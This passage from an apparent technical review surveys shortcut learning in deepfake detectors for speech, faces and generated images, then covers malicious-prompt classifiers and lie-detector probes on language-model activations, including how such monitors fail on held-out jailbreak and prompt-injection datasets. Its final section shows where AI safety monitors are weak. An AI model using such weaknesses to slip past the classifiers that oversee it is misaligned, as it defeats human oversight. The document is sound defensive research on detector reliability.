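When the edit switches classes between training and testing, the detector has learned a misleading link, but the edit itself may confuse any detector. To separate these effects, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, also tested detectors trained without the planted cue on the same edited files.

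For some edits, planting the cue in the training data accounts for almost all of the error. When only the test fakes were MP3 files, the ordinary GMM had an EER of 4.0%, and the GMM trained on compressed genuine clips had an EER of 99.99%. With noise in the test fakes, the figures were 21.1% and 99.98%.

Blanking the pauses of genuine test clips, by contrast, gave even the ordinary GMM an EER of 87.2%. Planting the cue in the training fakes added only about 3 points, bringing the EER to the 90.5% in the table. Since these clips are genuine, damaged evidence is an unlikely explanation. The GMM had probably learned from the unaltered benchmark that natural pauses indicate genuine speech, or that very clean ones indicate a fake.

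Another control applied the same edit to every clip in the training and test sets. AASIST was this time trained with RawBoost, which adds random noise and distortion to training clips. When every clip was noisy, its EER was 4.1%, so the noise left enough evidence for the network to detect most fakes. But when the noise marked one class in training and the other in the test, the EER was at least 99.8%. The network relied on the noise even though it could have used the speech, as the work on simplicity bias would predict.

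With RawBoost, AASIST resisted most of the other planted cues. Its EER after a switch was about 36% for MP3 compression, 8% to 10% for loudness and around 2% for µ-law coding. Random distortion of both classes may make a faint cue like rounding error too unreliable to learn. Surprisingly, RawBoost offered no protection against noise, even though it adds noise itself.

All these experiments marked every training clip of one class. Artefacts in real benchmarks usually have exceptions, and theory suggests that exceptions can matter a lot, so the near-total reversals are best read as an upper limit. Sahidullah and colleagues varied the share of edited clips, but only in the test set, and error rates changed gradually between the extremes.

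To study the cues already in ASVspoof 2019, they also ran a regression on scores for unedited clips. Its main input was how much more typical a clip's share of non-speech was of genuine training clips than of fake ones. For both the GMM and AASIST, genuine clips scored higher when this input was higher, but fake clips scored lower. A detector that took plenty of silence as a sign of genuine speech would give clips with more silence higher scores in both classes. The regression therefore shows that scores vary with the amount of silence, but not that silence has the expected effect.

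### Watermarks on synthetic speech

Some companies deliberately plant a cue like this. Their speech generators add an inaudible watermark to every clip so that software can later identify the clip as synthetic. Human recordings don't have the watermark, so if a developer trains a detector on both kinds of audio, the watermark can predict the class almost perfectly.

Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, measured the effect with PerTh, the watermark that Chatterbox, a popular open-source generator, adds by default. They trained AASIST on two versions of ASVspoof 2019, one with the original clips and one with PerTh added to every training fake. They trimmed the silences at the start and end of the clips, which are the benchmark's best-known artefact, so the equal error rates (EERs) are less affected by it but higher than those usually reported. The EERs are averages over three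 training runs.

| Test clips | Ordinary detector | Detector trained on watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, watermark on fakes | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| ASVspoof 2019, no watermark | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASVspoof 2019, watermark on genuine clips | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, watermark on both | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, no watermark | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild, no watermark | 18.7% | 27.4% |

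The top row is the result a developer would see on a test set collected the same way as the training set, and it looks excellent. The other rows show three kinds of failure.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 80% of fakes that had no watermark, while the ordinary detector missed 37%. It also wrongly flagged 58% of genuine clips that carried a watermark, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary detector. It did about 9 points worse on ASVspoof 2021 and In-the-Wild, where neither class has the watermark. Nobody had tampered with those files, so the loss must come from what the detector failed to learn in training, as one would expect from gradient starvation.

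In the row with watermarks on both classes, the detector's EER is 17.4%, only slightly higher than the ordinary detector's, but at the fixed threshold it still flags 58% of genuine clips. The EER does not reflect this error rate because its calculation adjusts the threshold to suit the test set.

Müller and Debus attribute the failures to training because the watermark affected the ordinary detector so little. Its EERs varied between 10.7% and 16.4%, and the direction of the changes suggests that it scored watermarked clips as slightly more fake-like. But adding the watermark to genuine clips raised its EER by only 2.6 points, compared with 43.4 for the other detector. Two further networks, nes2net and TCM-ADD, gave similar results. After training on watermarked fakes, their EERs were at most 0.5% on watermarked fakes, 20% to 22% without watermarks, and 80% and 67% with watermarks on genuine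 speech.

The researchers then tested a commercial detector through its public interface, using 100 genuine English clips for each watermark. PerTh raised the average "fakeness" score from 7.8% to 19.3% and the false positive rate from 4% to 13%. The false positive rate was 10% with a watermark called SilentCipher, 7% with AudioSeal and 0% with WavMark. Nobody controlled the training data here, but the vendor confirmed that they had included a lot of speech with PerTh in it, which makes the shortcut a likely explanation. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, the company behind PerTh and Chatterbox.)

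With only 100 clips, the difference between 4% and 7% could easily be chance. Oddly, all the watermarks together raised the rate only to 8%, less than PerTh alone did. The commercial detector flagged close to 100% of fakes with or without a watermark, presumably because it had also learned real signs of synthesis from its larger training set. A detector can thus learn a shortcut that harms people with genuine recordings without any sign of a problem in its detection rate on fakes.

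Watermarking both classes removed the effect. Müller and Debus trained AASIST on the original clips plus a copy of every clip, genuine and fake, with the PerTh watermark added. On test sets without watermarks, its EER was 14.4% for ASVspoof 2019, 14.6% for ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% for In-the-Wild, about the same as the ordinary detector. Adding the watermark to genuine test speech changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. This is strong evidence that the association between watermark and class caused the failures, since the watermark was still in the training data and only that association had been removed. This fix works only for watermarks that the developer knows about and can apply.

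A watermark reliably indicates synthetic speech as long as nobody removes it or adds it to other recordings. Müller and Debus accept this, but they prefer to have separate software check for watermarks while the detector relies on traces of synthesis. That seems right, because separate software shows when it has found a watermark, while a detector that has learned to use watermarks includes them in a score that people will take as independent evidence.

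The same problem exists with visible marks on generated video. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested ten detectors on generated videos with the marks removed and on real videos with marks added. Accuracy fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points, and a placebo edit suggested that the retouching itself caused at most 2 points of the drop. The drops were larger for videos from Sora 2 (11 to 14 points) than for Pika and Open-Sora 2 (3 to 6), which the paper attributes to how prominent the marks are. Retraining with unmarked generated videos and marked real ones recovered only 3 to 4 points. This is consistent with the detectors relying partly on the marks, but it is weaker evidence than the speech experiment, where the same remedy restored the ordinary detector's performance.

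### Faces blended into a frame

Face swaps are a harder case, because the suspect cue comes from the manipulation itself. Face-swapping software typically produces a new face and then merges it into the original frame. The value of each pixel in the result is

I = M × F + (1 − M) × B

where F is the pixel from the new face, B is the pixel from the original frame, and M is a mask that runs from 1 inside the face to 0 outside it. Near the edge, M lies in between. If M is 0.25, a face pixel with a brightness of 200 and a background pixel with a brightness of 100 combine to give 125. This operation is called alpha blending. Even if the new face is flawless, its colour, sharpness or noise may not match the rest of the frame.

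Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* that leading detectors of manipulated faces respond mainly to traces of alpha blending, and much less to marks left by the generator or implausible details such as wrong shadows.

Yermakov and colleagues first replaced all the fakes in nine test datasets with self-blended images, which other researchers had invented as training material. To make one, software slightly alters a copy of a real photograph and blends the face from the copy back into the original. The image still shows the same person and contains nothing from a generator. GenD and ForAda, two detectors trained on FaceForensics++, separated the self-blended images from untouched ones with average AUROCs of 97.6% and 97.4%, although their training had included no self-blended images. A third detector, FS-VFM, reached 90.6%.

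So these detectors react strongly to manipulation that involves no generated content. That doesn't prove they depend on the manipulation when generator traces are also present. The altered copy may also differ from the original in sharpness or colour, so the cue could be something other than the blending.

The next test used an image encoder from Meta, trained on 720 real samples and 2,880 fakes from FaceForensics++ and evaluated on 15 datasets. The encoder was then trained again with 720 self-blended images added, labelled either real or fake.

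| Training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 89.3% |
| With self-blended images labelled real | 82.8% |
| With self-blended images labelled fake | 91.1% |

The same images helped or harmed depending on their label, so the amount of extra data cannot explain the difference. Other encoders showed the same pattern.

The drop of 6.5 points may understate the role of blending. With the extra images labelled real, half of the 1,440 real samples contain blending, but presumably nearly all the fakes do too, so blending remains a useful cue in training. However, the network might also have learned to accept altered colours and sharpness, and a control with altered but unblended faces would have helped to separate their effect from that of blending. An AUROC of 82.8% is also far above chance. This result alone is therefore not enough to support the claim that detectors "primarily"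 search for blending.

The effect also depends on the kind of blending. With Poisson blending, which matches the brightness gradients on both sides of the boundary, the mean AUROC was 88.2% for images labelled real and 89.7% for those labelled fake. With Laplacian blending, which merges coarse and fine detail separately, the figures were 87.3% and 89.3%. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ still recognised most images of both kinds, but relabelling them did much less harm.

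Another test used ordinary photo edits. Yermakov and colleagues took 178 real videos, brightened only the face and put it back in place. They also changed the overall brightness of some videos without the face edit, so that detectors could not identify the edited videos by brightness alone. When the brightened face had a sharp edge, GenD distinguished the edited videos from the others with an AUROC above 96% at a brightness increase of only 10%. With a blurred edge, it needed an increase of about 60% to do as well. With a sharp edge, ForAda and another detector, Effort, had AUROCs of around 80% at a 10% increase and about 98% at 20%.

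Here, comparing sharp and blurred edges isolates the effect of the boundary, because the face is equally bright in both cases. However, these edits were uncompressed and had an unusually hard edge, and a video from a social network would probably have a fainter one. FS-VFM was again the exception, with an AUROC that levelled off at about 75% even when the face was twice as bright.

If blending matters so much, a detector should be able to learn from it alone. Yermakov and colleagues trained one, BlenD, on 25,000 real faces and the same number of self-blended images. Its mean AUROC on 15 datasets was 91.3%, slightly ahead of GenD at 90.4% and FS-VFM at 90.0%. The researchers trained BlenD on no deepfakes but used some to choose the final version. It also had more varied real images than the other detectors, so its lead does not come from blending alone.

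In a fairer comparison, Yermakov and colleagues kept the real images the same and replaced each training set's own fakes with self-blended ones. On DeepSpeak v2, a recent dataset, the swap raised the mean AUROC on other datasets from 67.6% to 90.0%. It also helped with three of the four other training sets. The exception was FaceForensics++, where the dataset's own fakes did slightly better, at 88.8% against 87.6%. The researchers suggest that those fakes already contain so much blending that self-blended images add little.

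### Whether blending is a shortcut

Yermakov and colleagues call blending a shortcut, but it behaves differently from the silences in ASVspoof 2019. When they labelled self-blended images as real, the AUROC fell by only 1.9 points on FaceForensics++, from 96.6% to 94.7%, but by nearly 7 points on average on the other 14 datasets. The network had found other cues that worked almost as well on the benchmark but transferred poorly. Blending is most of what still works on new collections of face swaps, where a shortcut would be expected to fail.

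Blending traces come from the face-swapping method itself, not from how someone assembled the files. Anyone who uses this method has to merge the new face into the frame, and a dataset's curator cannot remove the traces by saving all the files in the same format. Blending is therefore legitimate evidence for a detector meant to identify replaced faces, much as vocoder marks are for synthetic speech.

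Face blending becomes a shortcut when a detector is meant to identify machine-generated pictures. Flagging a portrait with a brightened face is then a false alarm, while a fully generated video passes because it contains no blended face. *TwinD*, a follow-up from November by the same group, found that no earlier face-manipulation detector exceeded a mean AUROC of 78.1% on fully generated faces. The detectors in these tests were trained on FaceForensics++, in which every fake is a blended face, so nothing in their training separated blending from machine generation.

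The follow-up, *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026), also supports the idea that blending and generator traces are separate cues. The team trained one detector only on real frames with a round patch of an altered copy blended in, using no generator or face-shaped mask. Its mean AUROC on ten datasets of blended fakes was 97.2%, compared with 96.6% for a detector trained on the fakes in FaceForensics++. The round-patch detector also trained on extra real faces, which may account for its small lead, but it clearly did not need training on swapped faces to recognise them.

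They trained another detector only on real frames that had passed wholly or partly through a video generator's autoencoder, which leaves traces in the pixels it reconstructs. Its mean AUROC on the same ten datasets was 64.9%. On one of them, DFDM, it was 0.2%, which means the detector almost always scored real videos as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Nobody had planted a reversed cue in DFDM, but a result that extreme suggests that its real and fake videos differ systematically in how they were processed, and that the real ones happen to look more like an autoencoder's output.

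## Training sets built to remove known cues

Developers who suspect that a detector relies on a cue can remove the cue from the training data and retrain. If nothing else has changed and the new detector does better on other data, the cue was doing harm. In two examples described earlier, giving both classes of GenImage the same JPEG quality improved transfer between generators, and watermarking genuine speech as well as fakes undid the harm from watermarking fakes alone. But most published repairs change several things at once, so identifying which change produced the improvement takes some care.

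### Making each fake from a photograph

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are latent diffusion models, which contain an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder D turns such a grid back into a picture. To generate a new picture, the model starts from a grid of random numbers, removes noise from it in many steps and sends the result through D, so all its pictures carry marks from the decoder.

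Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, used this to make training fakes from photographs. For each photograph x, the fake is

x′ = D(E(x))

with no denoising in between. The copy has the same subject, dimensions and framing as the original and looks almost identical, so a detector has little to go by except the decoder's marks. They copied 179,257 photographs with the autoencoder of an early latent diffusion model and trained a ResNet-50 to tell originals from copies. They compared it with Corvi, an earlier detector with the same kind of network and the same sources of photographs, whose fakes came from text prompts.

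The fakes in Corvi's training set were all 256 pixels square, while many of the photographs were larger. During training, software cut a random piece out of each picture and resized it to 256 pixels, which enlarged the pieces of fakes but often shrank the pieces of photographs. To test whether Corvi had learned this difference, the researchers resized 500 photographs and 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Corvi's scores fell sharply when the fakes were shrunk and rose when the photographs were enlarged. The scores of the detector trained on copies changed much less, and it did poorly only when the fakes became very small.

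The new detector also found more fakes from generators outside its training data. It detected 94.9% of pictures from a generator called Playground, compared with 82.1% for Corvi. Its rate rose to 99.5% when each training batch contained photographs together with their copies, cropped in the same way. After random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes, Corvi detected 24.3%, the new detector 61.3%, and the version trained on paired batches 76.4%, with false positive rates below 2%. Removing the size cue probably explains only part of the improvement. Playground has a much larger denoising network than the early model, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues suspect that Corvi had partly learned traces of the old denoising network, which the copies used to train the new detector cannot contain.

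Pairing photographs with copies helped more than enlarging the dataset. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector trained on 10,000 photographs and their copies found 98.1% of fakes in a mixed test set, while Corvi found 95.8% after training on ten times as many pictures. The researchers also trained a detector only on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs and copies of those patterns. It caught at least 98% of unaltered fakes from each of six generators, although it recognised only 85% of genuine photographs. Its training set contained no photographs, so it could not have learned what they tend to show.

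B-Free (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*) keeps the denoising steps. It sends each photograph through a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for inpainting, with nothing marked for replacement, so the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. The researchers then add pictures in which the model has replaced an object. The full set has 51,517 photographs and six fakes of each. They compared several training sets on pictures from seven other generators and three social networks. Accuracy in this table is the average for the two classes at a fixed threshold of 0.5. FLUX is one of the newer generators.

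| Fakes in the training set | Mean AUROC | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% | 51.5% |
| Copied through the autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Regenerated with denoising | 94.7% | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| Regenerated, with some objects replaced | 98.0% | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| The same with more replacements, scaling and noise | 99.3% | 96.4% | 92.3% |

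Training on copies instead of captioned fakes raised accuracy by 19 points but AUROC by only 1. The detector trained on captioned fakes gave most fakes higher scores than most photographs, but for several generators nearly all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold. On FLUX, it had an AUROC of 94.6% and an accuracy close to chance. The main effect of the mismatched training set was therefore a badly placed threshold. This is a serious fault in practice because a user without labelled examples cannot choose a better one.

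Replacing objects added another 11 points, but this step makes the fakes more varied rather than removing a known cue. Using the final 96.4% to judge how much harm such cues had done would therefore overstate the harm.

### Details that reconstruction does not copy

Pairing can remove cues that nobody has named, as long as the autoencoder preserves them, but it may not preserve the marks of file compression. Some of the photographs that Sundara Rajan and colleagues used had been compressed as WebP, a web image format, and the copies apparently lost the marks this left. When the researchers compressed fakes as WebP, the detector's scores for them dropped steeply, so it had learned to associate these marks with photographs. The detector trained on abstract patterns was much less sensitive to WebP.

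Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found a related mismatch. The copies have more fine detail than the original photographs because the decoder fills in what JPEG compression had removed. SAFE, an existing detector, flagged 93% of such copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a little of the finest detail. They think the drop was too large to come from lost evidence alone, though this test cannot rule that out.

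Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes each copy more like its original in two further steps:

1. Split both pictures into coarse and fine patterns, and replace the finest patterns in the copy with those of the photograph.
2. Mix the result, x″, with the photograph pixel by pixel: x_mix = r·x + (1 − r)·x″, where r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum.

When the same network was trained with and without DDA, DDA raised average accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on a version of GenImage with matched compression. It also raised detection of FLUX pictures from 64% to 87%.

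On Synthbuster, a set of uncompressed pictures from nine generators, accuracy for eight of the nine was between 85.8% and 86.3% without DDA and between 95.2% and 95.5% with it. All the generators share the same 1,000 real photographs, so such uniform figures suggest that the detector caught nearly every fake from these eight and made its errors on the photographs. It would then have flagged about 28% of the photographs without DDA and about 9% with it. Without DDA, the detector may have learned to take fine detail as a sign of a fake, which would lead it to flag uncompressed photographs because they keep their fine detail.

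This comparison does not separate the effects of the two steps. Mixing in the photograph also makes the generation traces fainter, which could train a more sensitive detector even if the fine detail already matched. Step 1 removes the mismatch in the finest patterns, but also any genuine generation traces there.

### Relying on one autoencoder

Pairing cannot teach a detector about traces that its autoencoder does not leave. FLUX stores 16 numbers at each position in its compressed grid, while most versions of Stable Diffusion store 4. Of 1,950 FLUX pictures, Corvi detected 3.2%, the detector trained on copies 9.6% and the version with paired batches 25.9%. (Chen and colleagues report 45% for a released version of the paired detector on their own FLUX pictures, so the choice of pictures matters too.)

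Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, added a second source of copies. They shrank each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then restored it with SRGAN, a network that enlarges pictures. SRGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image network. With otherwise identical settings, detectors did better on diffusion models when trained on autoencoder copies and better on GANs when trained on SRGAN copies.

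A single detector trained on both kinds of copy did not reliably combine these strengths, and on several test sets it did noticeably worse than the better single-source detector. Li and colleagues blame conflict between the two sources during training, but their measurements only weakly support this. The training updates from the two sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.015, so they were mostly unrelated, not opposed. Their final system, ACEF, trains a separate network on each source and then learns how to combine the two. The table compares it with DDA on nine GANs and nine other generators, mostly diffusion models, using two generations of the image encoder DINO.

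| Method | GANs, DINOv2 | Diffusion, DINOv2 | GANs, DINOv3 | Diffusion, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA, one source | 72.5% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| ACEF, two sources | 89.8% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 95.1% |

With DINOv2, the second source and the new architecture together raised accuracy on GANs by 17.3 points. Switching DDA to DINOv3 raised it by 16.7 points without a second source. How much a narrow set of fakes limits a detector therefore depends heavily on what its encoder has already learned. Adding sources also does not help on every generator. On FLUX, ACEF with DINOv2 scored 85.0%, compared with 93.0% for DDA.

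### Training on genuine data only

A more radical fix is to leave fakes out of the training set, so the detector has no difference between classes to learn. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, tried this after finding a shortcut in two audio-visual deepfake datasets. Both datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, start from YouTube clips of celebrities. Fakes in FakeAVCeleb are altered throughout, while those in AV-Deepfake1M have individual words and the matching lip movements changed.

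In both FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, the fakes open with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence and the genuine clips with background noise, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof 2019. Ranking clips by the length of this silence gave an AUROC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M. The researchers suspect the fakes' audio tracks were slightly shorter than the video. They found no such silence in three other collections, though one had slightly uneven silences at the end.

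They then trimmed the openings of the test clips by whole video frames, to keep sound and picture in sync. On AV-Deepfake1M, the AUROC of RawNet2, which uses only sound, fell from 99.9% to 88.1%. The AUROC of MDS, which measures mismatch between sound and picture, fell from 99.2% to 54.9%. The drops on FakeAVCeleb were smaller, at 2.6 points for RawNet2 and 16.6 for MDS, presumably because its fakes are altered throughout and so contain more other evidence of manipulation. The AUROC of AVAD, an earlier detector trained only on genuine clips, did not change on either dataset, but on AV-Deepfake1M it was already close to chance, at 52.9%.

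Their own detector, AVH-Align, looks for poor agreement between sound and lips:

1. AV-HuBERT, a network trained on speech and lip movements, turns the sound and the picture into separate lists of features, 25 times a second.
2. A small network gives a score Φ(i, k) for how well the sound at moment i matches the picture at moment k.
3. Training on 45,000 genuine clips raises the probability exp Φ(i, i) / Σₖ exp Φ(i, k), where k runs over about 30 neighbouring moments. The true match should score higher than the others.
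4. In use, the detector scores a clip as more likely to be fake the worse the match, and the worst moments count most.

For comparison, they trained the same small network on labelled genuine and fake clips. These are the AUROCs:

| Training clips | FakeAVCeleb | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, from FakeAVCeleb | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
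| Labelled, from AV-Deepfake1M | 77.5% | 70.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |
| Genuine only | 94.6% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

On AV-Deepfake1M, trimming lowered the labelled detector's score by 16.9 points and that of the genuine-only detector, AVH-Align, by 2.4, leaving them almost level. Training without fakes therefore did not uncover more evidence in that dataset. It did improve transfer to FakeAVCeleb, where AVH-Align scored 94.6% and the labelled detector at most 77.5%. Part of this gap came from AVH-Align's larger set of genuine clips, but it still scored 89.1% when trained on only the 8,782 that the labelled detector had used. Smeu and colleagues never trained on trimmed clips, a much simpler fix that might have recovered some of the labelled detector's losses.

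They also found that a good score on a second dataset can be misleading. When they replaced the small network with a single linear layer and trained it on labelled clips from FakeAVCeleb, it scored 85.9% on AV-Deepfake1M. The score fell to 66.6% after trimming, because much of the transfer had come from an artefact that the two datasets share.

Artefacts can still affect a detector trained without fakes. AV-Deepfake1M was built by separating and recombining the audio and video, which can leave them slightly out of sync even where the speech is unaltered. AVH-Align scores some of these passages as suspicious. It did not learn to do so from labels, but the processing may still improve its benchmark score.

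Image detectors of this kind have a similar weakness. ZED, by Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, uses a lossless compressor trained on photographs, which predicts the probability of each pixel value from coarser versions of the picture and nearby pixels. The basic measure is

D = actual coding cost − expected coding cost

where the actual cost is the average of −log p for the pixel values in the picture and the expected cost is the entropy of the predictions. Photographs should have a D near zero. The best of four measures based on D had an average AUROC of 90.0% over 30 test sets, about the same as the 89.4% of Corvi, which had trained on fakes.

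ZED's results depended on the photographs used to train its compressor. After training on the Open Images collection, it did well when the test photographs came from LAION but badly when they came from ImageNet. Cozzolino and colleagues also warn that it may fail on heavily compressed or resized photographs, which no longer fit its model. A processing difference that a detector trained on labelled images might learn as a shortcut can therefore also mislead ZED, by making photographs differ from those it was trained on. Fakes also influenced the design. In early experiments, some took fewer bits to encode than expected, so the researchers added measures that ignore the sign of D. For one set of pictures from the generator GLIDE, this raised the AUROC from 23.2% to 89.4%.

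### Repairing a speech benchmark

Wang and colleagues report that the ASVspoof 5 benchmark uses crowdsourced speech from about 2,000 people in varied acoustic conditions, compared with about 100 people in earlier editions. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the training part has fakes from eight text-to-speech systems, the development part has fakes from five other text-to-speech systems and three voice-conversion systems, and the evaluation part has 16 attacks. In the evaluation part, the organisers passed both genuine and fake speech through a range of codecs, so compression does not mark one class, unlike in GenImage.

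ASVspoof 5's organisers evened out the silences only in the evaluation set. A detector can still learn the silence shortcut from the official training data, although the shortcut no longer helps its final score. Developers have to trim the training clips themselves to remove it.

In *ASVspoof 2021*, the organisers removed different pauses from the 2021 recordings and measured the effect with a detection cost, where lower is better. Removing only the pauses between words gave a cost of 0.471, slightly above that for untouched speech. Removing only the silences at the two ends gave 0.908, close to the 0.961 for removing both. These results suggest that a repair can trim the ends and leave the pauses between words, and any evidence in them, mostly alone.

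Müller and colleagues object only to the uneven length of the silence at the ends of recordings, not to the silence itself. Dataset builders could therefore cut the silences in real and fake recordings to similar lengths instead of removing them. In ASVspoof 2019, however, the typical fake has almost no opening silence, so matching it would leave very little silence to analyse.

### Augmentation and loss functions

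Augmentation makes random changes to training clips of both classes, so that the property it changes becomes a less reliable guide to the class. Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Silence*, tested one such method, RawBoost, on a small version of AASIST. These are the EERs:

| Test clips | Ordinary training | With RawBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, untouched | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, noise on genuine clips | 35.5% | 13.3% |
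| ASVspoof 2019, MP3 compression on genuine clips | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| ASVspoof 2019, silence removed | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed | 21.8% | 17.5% |

RawBoost roughly halved the errors on telephone speech and helped with noise and MP3 compression, but not with missing silence, as might be expected since it changes the sound of a clip but not the length of its pauses. When the researchers removed silence from the training clips as well, the EER was 18.7% without RawBoost and 19.7% with it.

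In the same experiments, adding noise or MP3 compression to the fakes usually lowered the EER slightly, while adding either to genuine clips always raised it. The detectors had apparently learned to treat poor sound quality as a sign of a fake, which is a reasonable rule for a benchmark whose genuine speech comes from a studio. The pattern remained after Shim and colleagues removed silences from both the training and test clips.

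Debiasing losses instead give more weight to hard training examples. If a shortcut makes most examples easy, the hard ones may be those where it fails, so this weighting should push the network towards other evidence. Shim and colleagues tried three such losses, and the EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose from 1.39% to between 1.45% and 1.67%. A loss that favours easy examples lowered it to 1.35%. They conclude that detectors need better models of genuine speech, but the differences are tiny. The silence shortcut also improves scores on this test set, so a loss that weakened the shortcut might well have raised the error rate. A comparison on trimmed clips would be more informative.

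### Cues that remain and cues that repairs add

Trimming, matching codecs and ordinary augmentation address only known cues. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, argue that image detectors will find others, so they add small amounts of noise to the encoder's features during training without targeting any particular cue. As evidence of a remaining shortcut, they report that the training loss drops to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps without noise, but stays near 0.3 with random noise. The fast drop could equally mean that a strong encoder makes real generation traces easy to find. They report gains in average accuracy of up to 8 points, but noise can improve a detector in ways other than suppressing shortcuts.

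Repairing a training set can also introduce a new difference between real and fake images. B-Free makes some of its fakes by pasting the original background back around a generated object. This leaves a boundary between generated and original pixels, much like the edge of a swapped face, and a detector that had learned it could flag an ordinary photomontage. Testing B-Free on montages made only from photographs would show whether it does. Repairs to classifiers of malicious prompts have also had problems in tests on held-out sources.

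Even trimming silence can affect genuine and fake clips differently. Elabid and Arar left a clip untrimmed if trimming would have reduced it to less than half a second. With their strictest cut-off, this rule exempted 4.7% of the genuine clips in In-the-Wild but only 1.8% of the fakes.

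## Holding out whole sources: detectors of malicious prompts and of lies

Trimming silences or matching compression works only if developers know which cue to remove. A leave-one-dataset-out test doesn't require that knowledge. Researchers train a detector on all their datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Features that merely identify a training source shouldn't help the detector on the dataset left out.

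The test suits safety classifiers such as detectors of malicious prompts, whose training data often pool many sources. Malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks use role-play or framing to overcome a model's safety training. Prompt injections are instructions that an outsider has placed in material the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. Some detectors of malicious prompts are small language models that read the text. Others are probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input a larger language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. Safety classifiers also include lie detectors, which are mostly probes and aim to tell whether a language model is stating something it believes to be false.

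### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin pooled 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged the smallest dataset into a similar one for the tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, 11 contain only malicious or only benign prompts. The main detector is a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. By this method the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. With whole datasets left out, it had 0.912. Across this and three other language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points:

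| Language model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation did not predict that the probes on the two Qwen models would do so much worse than the others. Results for single datasets vary even more. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the responses of software tools, was held out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

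The AUROC of 0.912 was computed from the pooled scores of 17 different probes, which may not be on the same scale. An attack from one dataset can therefore rank below a harmless prompt from another even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. Some of the failure is real, though, because the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 within the six datasets that contain both classes, where one probe gives all the scores. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, also appear word for word in another dataset, which makes the test slightly too easy.

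### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probe had learned, Fomin also trained it on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

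rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without dataset A, 2.1 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full coefficient are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15. The feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.15, and most of its weight came from dataset C. A negative retention means that the feature counts as evidence for the opposite class when one of the datasets is left out.

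Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 on Gemma. The share on Llama rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack to anyone who checked only this ratio.

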